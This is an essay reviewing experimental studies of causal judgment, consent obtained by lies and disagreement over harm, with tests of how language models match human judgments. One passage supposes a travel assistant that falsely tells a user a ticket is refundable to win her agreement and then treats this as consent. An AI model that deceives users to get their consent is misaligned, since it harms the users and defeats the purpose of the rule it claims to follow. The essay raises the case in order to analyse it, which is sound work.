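The formula also fails on a comparison that the researchers did not emphasise. Suppose Billy and Suzy both follow the rules, so that both acts have the same normality, q. Billy's strength is 1 − q + q² if the detector needs two people and q if one is enough. The first is larger by (1 − q)², so the formula predicts that people will never rate Billy as less of a cause when both are needed. But people rated him 3.37 when both were needed and 4.18 when one was enough. The formula predicts the direction in which breaking a norm changes a rating,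 but it predicts the ratings themselves poorly.

### Fired "because of" age

American statutes often forbid actions taken "because of" a person's age, sex or other characteristic. In *The Causation Canon*, Sperino (2023) says the Supreme Court now assumes that any causal wording in a statute requires but-for cause. She traces this assumption to 2013 and says it became certain only in 2020, although the Court describes it as ancient. In two employment cases, *Gross* and *Nassar*, the Court held that the plain meaning of "because of" requires but-for cause.

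Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, tested that claim on a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. He modeled his stories on the Court's cases. In one, an employer had two reasons for firing a worker, one of which was the worker's age, and participants said whether the employer had fired him "because of" his age.

Macleod varied whether age was necessary for the decision and whether it was sufficient, which gave four versions. As an invented example, suppose the employer's other reason for firing the man was lateness. If the employer would have fired him for either reason alone, age was sufficient but not necessary, so it fails the but-for test. If the employer would have fired him only for both reasons together, age was necessary but not sufficient, so it passes.

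The law professor Marcia McCormick summarises the results in a review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work. A sizeable majority thought the employer had acted "because of" the improper reason even when that reason was neither necessary nor sufficient. Whether it was sufficient affected the answers much more than whether it was necessary. Most people seemed to apply something like a "substantial factor" test, under which a reason counts if it contributed enough. The minority were as confident as the majority that theirs was the only correct reading.

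A worker who proves that his age contributed to his firing, but not that he would otherwise have kept his job, loses under the Court's reading but would win under the public's. The survey is good evidence against the Court's claim about ordinary language. It can't show what the words meant to the public decades ago, when Congress passed some of these laws, although the meaning of "because of" has probably changed less than that of many terms.

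Macleod's results are hard to reconcile with the formula for causal strength. Age is an improper reason for firing someone, so its c should be low and the formula should give most of the weight to necessity, but his participants gave more weight to sufficiency. This may be because his stories involve two motives of one employer, while the motion detector story involves the acts of two people. If age alone would have been enough to get someone fired, the employer must have cared about it a lot, and people may take "because of" to refer to the strength of the motive.

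The survey also gives some evidence that blame doesn't fully explain people's answers. Small changes in the causal wording altered those answers even when the conduct was highly blameworthy. If people had only wanted to condemn the defendant, the wording should have mattered little.

### An air rifle and an open ditch

Proximate cause raises the problem of choosing among causes more directly. In the 1920s, a New York shopkeeper named Markowitz illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old. The boy's mother tried to return it, and hid it when Markowitz refused to take it back. Six months later, the boy found it and took turns with a friend shooting at a target on a cellar door. A shot went through the door and blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held Markowitz liable, reasoning that the "active force" of his sale had not yet come to rest.

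Legal formalists think proximate cause is a fact that judges discover. Legal realists reply that nobody can observe an "active force" coming to rest, and that the judges decided Markowitz ought to pay and then called him the cause. The experiments suggest a position between the two. A judge may first think the sale was wrong, which makes it seem more of a cause. That causal judgment then helps her decide who should pay, whereas the realists think she decides who should pay first.

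Two decisions about open ditches fit this account. In both, a city had left a dangerous ditch open and someone forced the plaintiff into it. The court treated the city as a cause of the injury in the case where that person was careless, but not in the case where he pushed the plaintiff deliberately.

The formula gives the same order. Say the city's carelessness has a normality of 0.4. If the other person's act has a normality of 0.5, the city's causal strength is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If the act is a deliberate push with a normality of 0.1, the city's strength falls to 0.64. A court that required 0.7 would hold the city liable only in the first case. But the formula doesn't set that cut-off, and different judges may choose different ones. The evidence is also indirect, since the experiments measured how ordinary people use "cause" and did not ask judges to decide cases.

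### How early language models weighed norms

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories about causation from 20 published papers and got 25 yes-or-no answers to each. In one story, Suzy is sitting on a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Billy climbs on, although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

Most people said yes to 48 of the stories and no to 50. The other 46, on which between 40% and 60% said yes, counted as ambiguous. GPT-4's answer (yes, no or ambiguous) matched people's on 43.1% of the stories. Always answering no would have matched on 35%.

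Even a perfect model could not have scored 100%, because 25 answers per story is a small sample. If 65% of the public would say yes to a story, a random sample of 25 people would still label it "ambiguous" about 37% of the time. The small sample can't explain all of GPT-4's errors, though. Among stories with a clear majority, GPT-4 gave a random "yes" story a higher chance of a yes than a random "no" story only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

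To find out why the models differed from people, experts labelled each story with up to six factors:

- whether the outcome required both events or only one
- whether the person knew what might happen
- whether the norm was a rule or just what usually happens
- whether the event was normal
- whether it was an action or an omission
- whether it came early or late

The researchers then compared the average rate of yes answers with and without each feature. People answered yes about 25 percentage points more often when the event was abnormal. The effect was larger for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and absent in the smallest models. People were also more likely to call an event the cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual. GPT-4 and the first version of Claude were too, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were more likely to call an event the cause if it was merely unusual.

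The larger models seem to have understood the stories, and could apparently recognise that someone had broken a norm but still give it a different weight than people do. The researchers read GPT-4's explanations for ten of its causation errors and found none that got the facts wrong. Another version of GPT-3.5 could identify the factors in a story with 85.5% accuracy after seeing a few examples.

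This analysis can't show whether models reverse the effect of breaking a norm when either event alone is enough to cause the outcome, because it averages those stories with ones where both events are needed. In the experiment with Billy and Suzy, breaking a rule added 2.24 points when both events were needed and removed 0.93 when either was enough. The simple average is a gain of about 0.66 points, which a model could match without any reversal.

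### Has the gap closed?

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, reused 142 of these stories, again with "ambiguous" as a possible answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing, and sometimes failed to account for the role of norms. With so few stories, its score is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4's 43%. These results show little sign of progress on the stories between 2023 and early 2025, though newer models may do better.

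Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built a larger test with 1,093 items. Their method has the model judge several features of each event, such as whether it was necessary, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. A fixed procedure then turns these judgments into a yes-or-no answer about whether the event was a cause. They report that this method consistently brought models closer to human answers.

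The improvement is weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests. The researchers started with 133 published stories, added 30 by changing the question, and had GPT-4o rewrite these into 930 more. They kept the original answers for the rewritten stories instead of asking people again. They also checked that their procedure produced the expected answer for every rewritten story, so for most of the test, the procedure is known to work if the model gets the facts right. The test also allows only yes or no answers, so it can't measure whether a model recognises a borderline case.

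Some researchers now put the psychological finding into the prompt. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) tells small models that an ordinary person usually doesn't call an action "the cause" if it was normal or permitted, but does if it was abnormal or prohibited. A model that follows this advice should get the pen case right. It would get the motion detector case wrong when one person is enough to set it off, because Billy's arrival was prohibited and this led people to rate him as less of a cause.

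Models do distinguish between ways two causes can combine. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) asked people and models how likely it was that a cause was present, given what else had happened. If either of two causes can produce an effect, and one of them is known to be present, the other becomes less likely because the first already explains the effect. Most models made this adjustment strongly, while people made it only weakly. The stories did not involve norms, so the results don't show whom a model would call the cause when two people acted and one broke a rule.

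The reported results of these tests don't show whether models make the reversal, but it would be easy to check. A researcher could write a new story, since models may have learned the published ones in training. For example, two engineers each install an update and a server crashes. The researcher could vary whether one engineer had permission and whether the crash required both updates or either one alone was enough, then present each of the four versions in a separate conversation.

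If the model judges as people do, it should rate an engineer who installed the update without permission as more of a cause than one who had permission when the crash required both updates, and as less of a cause when either update alone was enough. A model that has only learned to pick the rule-breaker would rate the engineer without permission as more of a cause in both cases. If a company used such a model to investigate its failures, the reports would overstate what rule-breakers had caused, at least by the standards of the people reading them.

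## Does consent obtained by deception count as consent?

Consent can distinguish surgery from assault, or a sale from a theft, but the law doesn't always define it for the people who have to apply it. The jury at Bill Cosby's second sexual assault trial asked the judge for the legal definition of consent, and he told them to decide for themselves.

On the standard philosophical view, a lie undermines consent if it concerns something that matters to the decision. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) imagine that Riya refuses to sleep with anyone who is in a relationship, and Owen falsely tells her he is single. Riya gives Owen permission to touch her only if he is single, so she hasn't consented to the sex they have. Philosophers disagree about why lies have this effect. Bromwich and Millum reject the philosopher Tom Dougherty's explanation and trace the problem to what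 the liar tells the other person, but they agree with him that the consent is invalid.

### Lies about marriage, insurance and termites

In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) tested whether ordinary Americans share this view. In her stories, a person will agree to something only on one condition. The other person knows this, falsely says the condition is met, and gets a yes. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank, who is married, tells her he isn't. Online participants rated how much the deceived person had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

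| What the person agreed to | The lie | Average rating | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | He is unmarried | 77 | 100 |
| Ankle surgery | Insurance will pay | 67 | 97 |
| A police search | They are looking for drugs, not guns | 82 | 58 |
| A brain scan for research | The study is about Alzheimer's disease | 73 | 51 |
| Buying a house | It has no termites | 73 | 48 |
| Sex | He does not have HIV (he infects her) | 49 | 52 |

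Only 12% of participants rated Ellen's consent below 50, and 32% gave it the full 100. Participants still rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100. For the surgery, 66% rated consent above 50. Sommers repeated the first five stories with a nationally representative sample, of whom 231 passed an attention check. Most of these participants also thought the person had consented, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the five stories.

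The HIV story divided people most evenly. Ratings averaged 49 with a standard deviation of 42, so many must have been near the ends of the scale, which would not happen if everyone were simply unsure. If we treat each rating as that person's probability of saying yes, the disagreement score d is almost exactly 1, with about 0.7 due to differences between people and 0.3 to uncertainty within them. This split is rough because someone who answered 50 may have meant that the woman partly consented, rather than that they were unsure.

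### Did people only mean that she said yes?

Participants may have meant only that Ellen said yes. The legal theorist Peter Westen distinguishes factual consent, which is going along with something, from legal consent, which makes it permissible. He thinks a Texas grand jury confused the two in 1992. An intruder attacked a woman at knifepoint, and she agreed to sex if he wore a condom. The grand jury declined to charge him with rape, apparently because several jurors thought she had consented.

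Sommers tested this objection by comparing lies with threats. She asked 111 people about Kevin, who gets Ann to sleep with him either by lying that he is unmarried or by threatening to spread an embarrassing secret. Another group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Lie | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ann consented | 76 | 31 |
| Ann had sex of her own free will | 84 | 30 |
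| Ann gave Kevin permission | 82 | 57 |

The threat lowered the rating for "consent" by 44 points, even though Ann goes along with Kevin in both stories. People who took "consent" to mean only going along should have rated the two stories similarly. The threat lowered the rating for "permission" by only 25 points, which suggests that some people understand permission as closer to just saying yes. In a follow-up with 151 people, participants also saw less consent when Kevin had got Ann drunk than when he had lied to her.

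However, this comparison doesn't show that people think a yes obtained by a lie makes the act permissible, because they might use "consent" to mean a yes that nobody forced and still think that Kevin had no right to sleep with Ann. Another experiment, with 101 people, therefore also asked about punishment. A surgeon who is about to operate on Sophia's ankle offers to fix a bunion on her other foot while she is under anaesthetic. She will agree only if her insurance pays, which he knows it won't. In one version he tells her the truth and she says no, in the other he lies and she says yes, and in both he fixes the bunion.

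| | Truth, and she says no | Lie, and she says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia consented (0 to 100) | 8 | 42 |
| Punish him for operating against her wishes (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Would find him liable for battery as a juror | 69% | 60% |

Participants thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating when Sophia had said yes, and Sommers concludes from this that people treat deceived agreement as real consent. The result partly supports that conclusion, but 60% still said that he had committed battery, which the question defined as intentionally touching someone without authorisation. This was not significantly different from the 69% who said so when she had not said yes. Sophia's average consent rating was below the midpoint, and much lower than the rating for the ankle surgery in the first set of stories. People seem to think that a yes obtained by a lie makes the operation less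 wrong, but many don't think it makes the operation permissible.

The objection is therefore partly right. Sommers didn't ask people separately whether Sophia said yes and whether her yes entitled the surgeon to operate. Asking the same people both questions would show how many think she said yes but that the surgeon wasn't entitled to operate.

### Being able to decide

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, came closer to separating the two questions by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent." Their stories were about how people decide, not about lies. In each experiment, the character says yes after careful thought, says yes without thinking despite being able to, or is unable to think the decision through.

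| Average agreement that the consent was valid (1 to 7) | Thinks carefully | Able to, but doesn't | Unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with a specific failing such as giving in to impulse (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Selling a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

Ratings of consent were lower in all three experiments when the person was unable to think the decision through. When the person could have thought it through but didn't, ratings were slightly higher in the first experiment and not significantly different in the second, even though the second specified that surgery was the wrong choice for that person. They were lower only in the third. Many philosophers and medical ethicists set a higher standard and require the decision itself to be reasoned or informed.

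The bracelet experiment also tested whether judgments of consent have practical consequences. Jessica is in hospital when Sam asks if he can sell her diamond bracelet. She says yes, and a stranger called Melanie buys it online. When Jessica had thought carefully, 81% of participants said the bracelet now belonged to Melanie. This fell to 57% when she hadn't bothered to think, and to 21% when strong medication had left her unable to. Jessica said yes every time, so participants' judgments depended on more than her answer. The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing comprehension checks, so the exact percentages may not hold for the wider public.

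These results suggest that people may think Ellen consented because Frank's lie gave her a false belief but left her able to think and choose. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers offer this explanation tentatively, and it can't be complete. Ann can think just as clearly when Kevin threatens her, but people mostly deny that she consented. Most people also think certain lies defeat consent, even though the victim can still think clearly.

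### Lies about the act and lies about the reasons for it

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of fraud. Fraud in the factum is a lie about what the act is, and fraud in the inducement is a lie about a reason for agreeing to it. Under the traditional rule, only the first invalidates consent. If a doctor says he will examine a patient's abdomen and examines her ears instead, she has not consented to the examination. If he lies about the price and then examines her abdomen as agreed, her consent is still valid.

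Sommers found a similar pattern when she gave 152 people one of three stories about Alexandra. In one, her boyfriend's identical twin gets into her bed and pretends to be him. In the others, the man she is seeing lies about having HIV or about being married. The average consent ratings were 26 for the twin, 46 for HIV and 79 for marriage. The average ratings of how far the man had raped her were 73, 34 and 5, in the same order.

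The twin's lie may defeat consent because the other person's identity is part of the act, or because people care so much about it. Sommers separated these explanations in an experiment with 604 people. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to do something useful. In one version, the professor promises to examine his abdomen but examines his ears instead. In the other, the professor falsely tells him that the students will learn something new. Participants recognised that the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but they thought he had consented more in that version. The result was the same for stories about a purchase and a tattoo.

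Ordinary judgments therefore roughly follow the traditional distinction, but the law doesn't apply it everywhere. A buyer who signs a contract because of a lie about termites can usually cancel it, although most people think he consented. The public is stricter than the law about threats. In most American states, for example, getting sex by threatening to reveal a secret isn't rape.

The distinction is also hard to apply, because whether a lie is about the act depends on how we describe the act. In 1888, a New York court upheld a man's conviction for kidnapping a woman he had tricked into boarding a ship to Panama. He had promised her work as a governess but planned to put her in a brothel. Two years later, a court heard about a man lured onto a ship to Mexico by the promise of a railway job at $35 a month, but the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not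 a crime." If the act is leaving to take up a particular job, the first lie was about the act and the second was about the pay, but both lies were about reasons if the act is simply boarding a ship.

In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for a way to identify lies about the act without first asking people about consent. She used two language tests of how people understand an action. The "by" test, which concerns whether someone does one thing by doing another, predicted people's judgments of consent, but a test based on what someone is "basically doing" did not.

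### Do models share the public's view?

Arbel ran Sommers's comparison on eight language models, and seven gave both of the human results. They rated the lie about a reason as mattering more to the victim than the lie about the nature of the act, but saw more consent after the lie about a reason. If each model had an independent 50% chance of giving each result, the probability that at least seven would give both is less than 1 in 2,000, though models trained on similar text are not really independent.

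Arbel thinks this shows that models have absorbed the public's idea of consent, because a model that repeated legal doctrine would have given the opposite answer. The general doctrine that a lie about something important defeats consent does predict the opposite answer, but the doctrine of fraud in the factum predicts exactly what the models did. The models could have learned the pattern from law books or from Sommers's 2020 article. New stories in which the two doctrines conflict with the public's view would be a better test.

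Jordan and Sommers (2024) studied a different effect of consent, and found that people judge sexual assault victims less favourably if the victims had consented to something else beforehand, such as intimacy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 for this effect by asking them to rate the moral character of a woman called Alicia on a nine-point scale. In one version a man assaults her, and in another she first agrees to intimacy, then wants to stop, and he forces her to continue. In the benchmark Liu used, people's ratings were 0.9 points lower when the victim had consented earlier, but the models' ratings were not lower.

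There is little evidence for this. Only two models, both versions of ChatGPT 5, gave usable ratings for both assaults, and both gave Alicia the maximum of 9.0 each time. Because of that maximum, the ratings could not have shown a slightly more favorable judgment of her in the first version. The study also had no question about whether any consent was valid, so it can't show whether models treat consent obtained by a lie as invalid.

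Liu also tested halo effects, in which a person's or company's prestige affects unrelated judgments. The models awarded employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation when the company that had discriminated against them was prestigious, while people in the human benchmark awarded about 3 times as much. An expert witness's university affected the models' answers much less than it affected people's.

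### When an AI system lies to get a yes

Suppose a company tells its travel assistant never to buy anything without the user's consent. A user says she will take a flight only if the ticket is refundable. The assistant falsely tells her it is, she says yes, and it buys the ticket. The company presumably meant to forbid this. But she got the flight she agreed to, and the lie was about a reason for agreeing, so Sommers's results suggest most people would say she consented. An assistant that used the word the same way could conclude it had followed the rule. If it had booked a flight to a different city, people would probably say she hadn't consented. Someone who considers the rule's purpose as well as its text might object to both purchases, but the company can't rely on the word "consent" to rule out the lie.

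Researchers who study AI manipulation can warn people in advance. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for potentially false claims. The researchers told them before they agreed to take part that the information might not be accurate, so they had accepted some risk of being misled, unlike the user of the travel assistant. The researchers also didn't hide that the chatbot was an AI, and they corrected the claims afterwards.

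The EU AI Act's rule on deception does not depend on consent. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques which aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

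These conditions are closer to the philosophers' view than to the public's, because they require that the deception changed the decision, not that the lie was about the act itself. The deceived person's agreement would not by itself make the deception lawful. But the requirement of significant harm excludes many ordinary lies. The false promise of a refund changed the user's decision, but the ban might not cover it, because losing the price of one ticket might not count as significant harm.

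## Disagreement over what counts as harmful

People may disagree about whether something is a "significant harm" for three reasons. They may disagree about how severe a harm must be to count as significant, for example whether losing the price of a plane ticket is enough. They may disagree about which effects are harms at all, such as offence, embarrassment or disrespect to a flag. They may also disagree about what will happen, since judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful requires guessing what a user will do with it, unlike judging whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

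Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without a key. Two people agree that burglary is harmful, and that a chatbot should refuse if more than 1% of the people who ask are burglars. One thinks 0.1% are and the other thinks 5% are, so they disagree about whether the chatbot should refuse, even though they agree on what every word means.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives some evidence that guesses about users' intent matter. Its raters judged requests that an existing safety filter had misclassified, and described what they thought the user intended. They agreed only moderately on whether a request was harmful, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A filter trained on both their labels and their descriptions scored 0.822, compared with 0.811 for one trained on the labels alone. The gain is small, but it suggests that the descriptions contained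 information that the labels did not.

### Wide and narrow ideas of harm

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" to describe how words such as "abuse", "trauma" and "bullying" have broadened in meaning. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* describes his example of bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful child. It now also covers aggression at work or on social media, and Haslam calls this extension to new kinds of behaviour horizontal creep. The word can also cover a single incident, and he calls this extension to less severe behaviour vertical creep. In the threshold model, horizontal creep changes which features count, and vertical creep lowers the threshold.

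Some of the evidence comes from about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles published between 1970 and 2018. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became relatively more frequent, and some concepts broadened. "Addiction", for example, became less closely associated with drugs and more with activities such as gaming. These abstracts show how psychologists write, and public usage may have changed at a different time or by a different amount.

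People living at the same time also differ over what counts as harmful. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* introduces a questionnaire measuring how broadly a person defines concepts of psychological harm. Its developers distinguish this breadth from empathy and from moral values. Someone can feel very sorry for a colleague whose boss shouted at her and still not call the experience trauma. The developers suggest that differences in breadth may contribute to the conflict between liberals and conservatives over what is harmful.

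### Wrong but not harmful

Ward and King (2018), in *Individual Differences in Reliance on Intuition Predict Harsher Moral Judgments*, studied strange acts that didn't obviously hurt anybody, such as cleaning with an old flag or having sex in a grandparent's bed. In the last of their five studies, students read each story for five seconds, then quickly pressed a key to say whether the act was immoral, whether it was harmful and whether it had a victim. Some stories described minor acts that were clearly harmful, such as lying on a CV. The table shows how many acts out of four the average student said yes to.

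| | Immoral | Harmful | Has a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ambiguous acts | 3.23 | 2.07 | 2.14 |
| Four clearly harmful acts | 3.42 | 3.28 | 2.99 |

On average, then, students called at least one of the four ambiguous acts immoral but not harmful. This result counts against the strongest form of a theory called dyadic morality, which holds that people automatically see harm in whatever they condemn. The result fits better with the view that people also condemn acts for being impure or disloyal.

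The students also differed in how readily they saw harm. If each had been about equally likely to say yes or no to each ambiguous act, independently of their other answers, the number of acts a student called harmful would have had a standard deviation of about 1.0. It was actually 1.33, so students who saw harm in one of these acts tended to see it in the others, as one would expect if some people have a wider idea of harm. Relying on intuition didn't explain much of this. Students who said they trusted their gut feelings called more of the ambiguous acts immoral (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation with calling them harmful was only 0.11 and not statistically significant.

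People condemn acts somewhat less when they have time to think. In the fourth study, people who first wrote about whether each act broke a moral principle or harmed anyone rated the acts' wrongness at 3.36 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.82 for people who did not write first.

### Which protests are violent?

Violence seems easier to classify than harm because people can see it. Three master's students in Germany tested this by surveying 265 people, and Bauer (2025) published the survey in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 4)*. Each participant read one of five versions of a story about protesters who illegally occupy a forest to stop a coal mine. In the mildest version, the protesters chain themselves to trees and let the police remove them peacefully. In the other four, they also block roads, either with or without throwing stones, and the people affected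 are either police officers or civilians.

About 38% called the peaceful protest violent, and about a third said that throwing stones at civilians was not violent. The disagreement scores for these two cases were about 0.94 and 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. Neither blocking a road nor replacing civilians with police officers significantly changed the answers.

With about 53 people for each version, the margin of error on the 38% is about 13 points, so the survey could easily have missed real differences between versions. Some participants may also have answered carelessly. But only about 5% of Tobia's participants denied that a car was a vehicle, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the third who found stone-throwing non-violent. In that version, the civilians first try to drag the chained protesters aside, so some participants may have seen the stones as self-defence. Others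 may have used "violent" to express disapproval, as when people call a peaceful but illegal occupation violent. Participants weren't asked for their reasons, so the results don't show which of these explanations is right.

### A hundred ratings of one conversation

Companies that train chatbots pay people, usually three to five per answer, to label answers as safe or unsafe. That is too few to show how the public divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per conversation, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing unreliable raters, they had ratings from 104 Americans for each of 350 conversations, and 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States for each of another 990.

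For the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A yes to any question counted as an "unsafe" verdict. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Safety experts at the company disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe.

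Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 said this was unsafe, 35 said it was safe and 8 were unsure. If a company drew five people at random from the 96 who reached a verdict, the chance that most of them had called it safe would be about one in four.

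Race clearly mattered in this example, since 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe. But most of the disagreement was within the two groups. The disagreement score can be split between and within groups, just as it can between and within people. The score is almost exactly 1 for all 48 raters together and averages 0.89 within the two groups, so the difference between the groups accounts for only about 11% of the disagreement, even though Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate such differences. Across the whole dataset, they found that race mattered largely in combination with other characteristics, especially gender.

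For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built DIVE, a later dataset on similar questions about AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 images paired with the prompts that produced them. Raters used a five-point scale to say how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it.

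Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This partly reflects how the researchers selected the images. They favoured ones that had divided six earlier judgments, and 53% of their images had between two and four "unsafe" verdicts out of six, compared with 17% in the collection they drew from. The differences between groups were small:

| Two raters drawn at random | Chance that the first gives the higher rating |
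|---|---|
| A woman and a man | 55% |
| A Black rater and a White rater | 57% |
| Someone aged 18–27 and someone aged 44 or over | 50.3% |

These figures measure how harmful the raters themselves found the images. The gaps were even smaller when raters estimated how harmful others would find them.

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. The ratio was close to 1 for most groups and highest, at about 1.4, for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Even at that ratio, a group whose agreement with outsiders was 0.24 would have an agreement of only about 0.34 among its own members.

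Small average differences between groups can still affect whether particular images are flagged. In simulations with five-person panels, South Asian, Latin American and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images that panels of other raters passed, out of 450 in the bias category. A company whose raters all came from one group would probably miss some of these images.

A third dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), recorded more about each rater. In it, 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Requests involving danger to children, self-harm or crime tended to get higher ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm tended to get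 lower ones. This suggests that many people give more weight to physical and immediate effects when deciding what is harmful.

### Is the skirt short, or does it break the dress code?

Raters' answers also depend on whether the question is about a feature or a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each rule, and 40 people judged each item.

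Half of them, the factual group, never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. The other half, the normative group, read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The factual group's answers yielded more violations for all four rules, though the numbers should have been the same if people applied rules by checking the facts and drawing the conclusion. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. It was usually larger for items people disagreed about.

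In a further test, the difference remained even when the factual group learned the purpose of the judgments, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The researchers suggest that people give the person or object the benefit of the doubt when they have to declare a violation, because a wrong accusation can hurt someone. In the threshold model, this raises the threshold for a violation, which mainly affects borderline items.

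Part of the difference could come from the method of counting, because three questions give people three chances to say yes by mistake. If people mistakenly answered yes to each question 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items would count as violations. The normative group was also less likely to select 11 of the 12 individual features, which suggests that counting isn't the whole explanation. However, they selected features as reasons for a verdict they had just given, so someone who had found no violation had little reason to select any.

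The difference carried over to image and text classifiers that the researchers trained on each set of labels and tested against the normative group's verdicts. Classifiers trained on factual labels wrongly reported more violations than those trained on normative labels. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as deliberately corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. DICES counts a conversation as "unsafe" if the answer to any of 16 questions is yes. This is similar to the factual method, so it may lead to more "unsafe" labels than asking directly whether the chatbot should have given that answer.

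### Can a model predict the split?

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* also tested whether reasoning helps models predict how people's answers split. Its material was hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. For each case, let p be the share of people who said yes and q the share that the model predicted. The study used two measures:

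- The correlation between p(1−p) and q(1−q) across cases. Since the disagreement score is 4p(1−p), this shows whether the model expects disagreement on the cases where people disagree.
- The average distance between p and q.

Both are necessary. If 80% of people say yes and the model predicts that 20% will, its prediction has the right amount of disagreement but is off by 60 percentage points.

When models stated the expected share directly, the average correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4 across tasks. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on cases that strongly divided people. It compares ordinary chat models that answered immediately, the same models told to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 models, whose developer trained them to reason at length, mostly on problems with one correct answer.

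| Task | Immediate answer | Step by step | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 |

Reasoning step by step helped the ordinary models on every task. The models trained to reason did worse than ordinary models reasoning step by step on every task, but usually better than ordinary models answering immediately. This advantage over immediate answers mostly disappeared when the prompt included examples. Making the models trained to reason think for longer rarely helped. In 85% of the 40 cases examined in which the two types of model disagreed, the models trained to reason concentrated on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models considered people's different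 backgrounds.

All fifteen averages are worse than a constant prediction of 50% would be. Between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority on every case in the table, so that prediction would never be more than 17 points off. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told that the cases were divisive, but a company looking for divisive cases couldn't tell them that either. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority view more than predictions of the split. On several tasks, much smaller programs trained on thousands of human ratings did better than any of the chat models. The models tested are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

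Another approach is to describe the raters to the model. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Google model to rate the DIVE images, with and without instructions to answer as, for example, an older Asian woman. The instructions raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.02 to 0.23. The human groups' ratings differed too little for the model learning each group's views to explain most of this gain. More likely, the longer prompt changed how the model approached the task. Giving the model the wrong group's description would test this.

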